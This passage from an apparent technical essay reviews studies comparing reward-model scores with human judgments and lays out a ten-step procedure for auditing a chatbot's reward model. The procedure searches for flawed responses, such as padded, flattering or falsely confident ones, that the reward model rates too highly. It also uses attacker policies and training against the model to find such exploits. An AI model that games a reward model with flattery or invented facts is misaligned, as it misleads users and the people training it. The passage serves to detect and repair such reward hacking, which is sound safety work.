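The exploit searches look for bad responses with high scores, but a reward model can also underrate good responses of a certain kind, such as spiritual replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this. The study used 50 open-ended prompts from real conversations, with ten pairs of responses to each. Twenty-five people judged every pair, and the researchers compared these judgments with scores from six leading reward models.

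The table shows the correlation between the reward models' preferences and people's, first for all 500 pairs and then for the 60% that people considered most similar in quality.

| Reward model | All pairs | Most similar 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.16 | 0.12 |
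| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated when several responses are about equally good. The drop in correlation between the columns is weak evidence for this. When people's ratings barely differ, much of the difference is due to chance, so even a very good reward model would correlate less well with the ratings. A more direct test would check whether a reward model gives clearly different scores to responses that people rate the same.

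The first column is more worrying because most of these reward models agreed only weakly with human judgements, even on the full set. A score based on how predictable each response was to an ordinary language model agreed more closely, with most correlations between 0.35 and 0.46. That fits the evidence that annotators prefer familiar text, although other explanations are possible.

*Artificial Hivemind* claims that different language models give much the same answers. If that is right, sampling from many models won't supply the varied responses needed to audit a reward model. In the paper's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reanalysed responses from 43 of the original study's models and found one dominant idea and many rare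 ones. The river appeared in 90% of responses and weaving in 3%.

The reanalysis also criticises treating embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign that responses have converged, because 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas exceeded that level. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The reanalysis doesn't address the reward models' scores. For an audit, it suggests that ordinary samples do contain some rare kinds of response.

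### An audit procedure

No study has tested a complete audit of this kind for a chatbot's reward model. The steps below combine the best-supported parts.

1. Define an error before searching. If the task has an answer key, use the exploit definition above. If not, take a response that people like, damage it in a known way, and confirm that people prefer the original. Count an error only if the damaged version scores higher by a set margin. A reward 0.4 higher, for example, means the model predicts that 60% of people would prefer the damaged version.

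2. Check that the scores are being read correctly. Shihab and Afrin's software failed to read one reward model's output and recorded zero for every change, which looked like perfect robustness. They noticed and excluded the result.

3. List the kinds of flaw and the kinds of response. For the grieving user, the flaws could be padding, flattery, false confidence, invented facts and saying nothing of substance, and the kinds of response could be spiritual, open and secular. That makes 15 cells.

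4. Try every cell, with several wordings in each. Twenty wordings in 15 cells take only 300 scoring calls per prompt. Use MAP-Elites only if the grid is too large for this, and compare it with random search on the same budget.

5. Look for errors outside the grid by training a policy against the reward model for a short time, or by using an attacker like Bukharin and colleagues'. When it finds a new kind of flaw, add it to the grid.

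6. Test for good responses with low scores. Collect pairs of different kinds that people like about equally, and check whether the reward model consistently favours one kind. With 25 ratings, the margin of error on an even split is about 20 percentage points, so average over many pairs.

7. Have people read the worst case in each cell. Report how many cells the search covered, how many contained errors at several margins, and how large the worst error was.

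8. Repair all the errors together. Mix a limited number of examples of each kind with ordinary preference data, and keep some prompts and at least one kind of flaw out of training.

9. Attack the repaired model from new starting points, including in cells that had no errors before. Count a cell as repaired only if the new attack fails, and check that the model still ranks ordinary responses correctly.

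10. Train or select responses with at least two different policies against the repaired model, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. Compare the length, confidence and flattery of the results with those from the old reward model, and have people judge a sample. In repeated training, do this again whenever the policy starts writing kinds of response that the last audit did not include.
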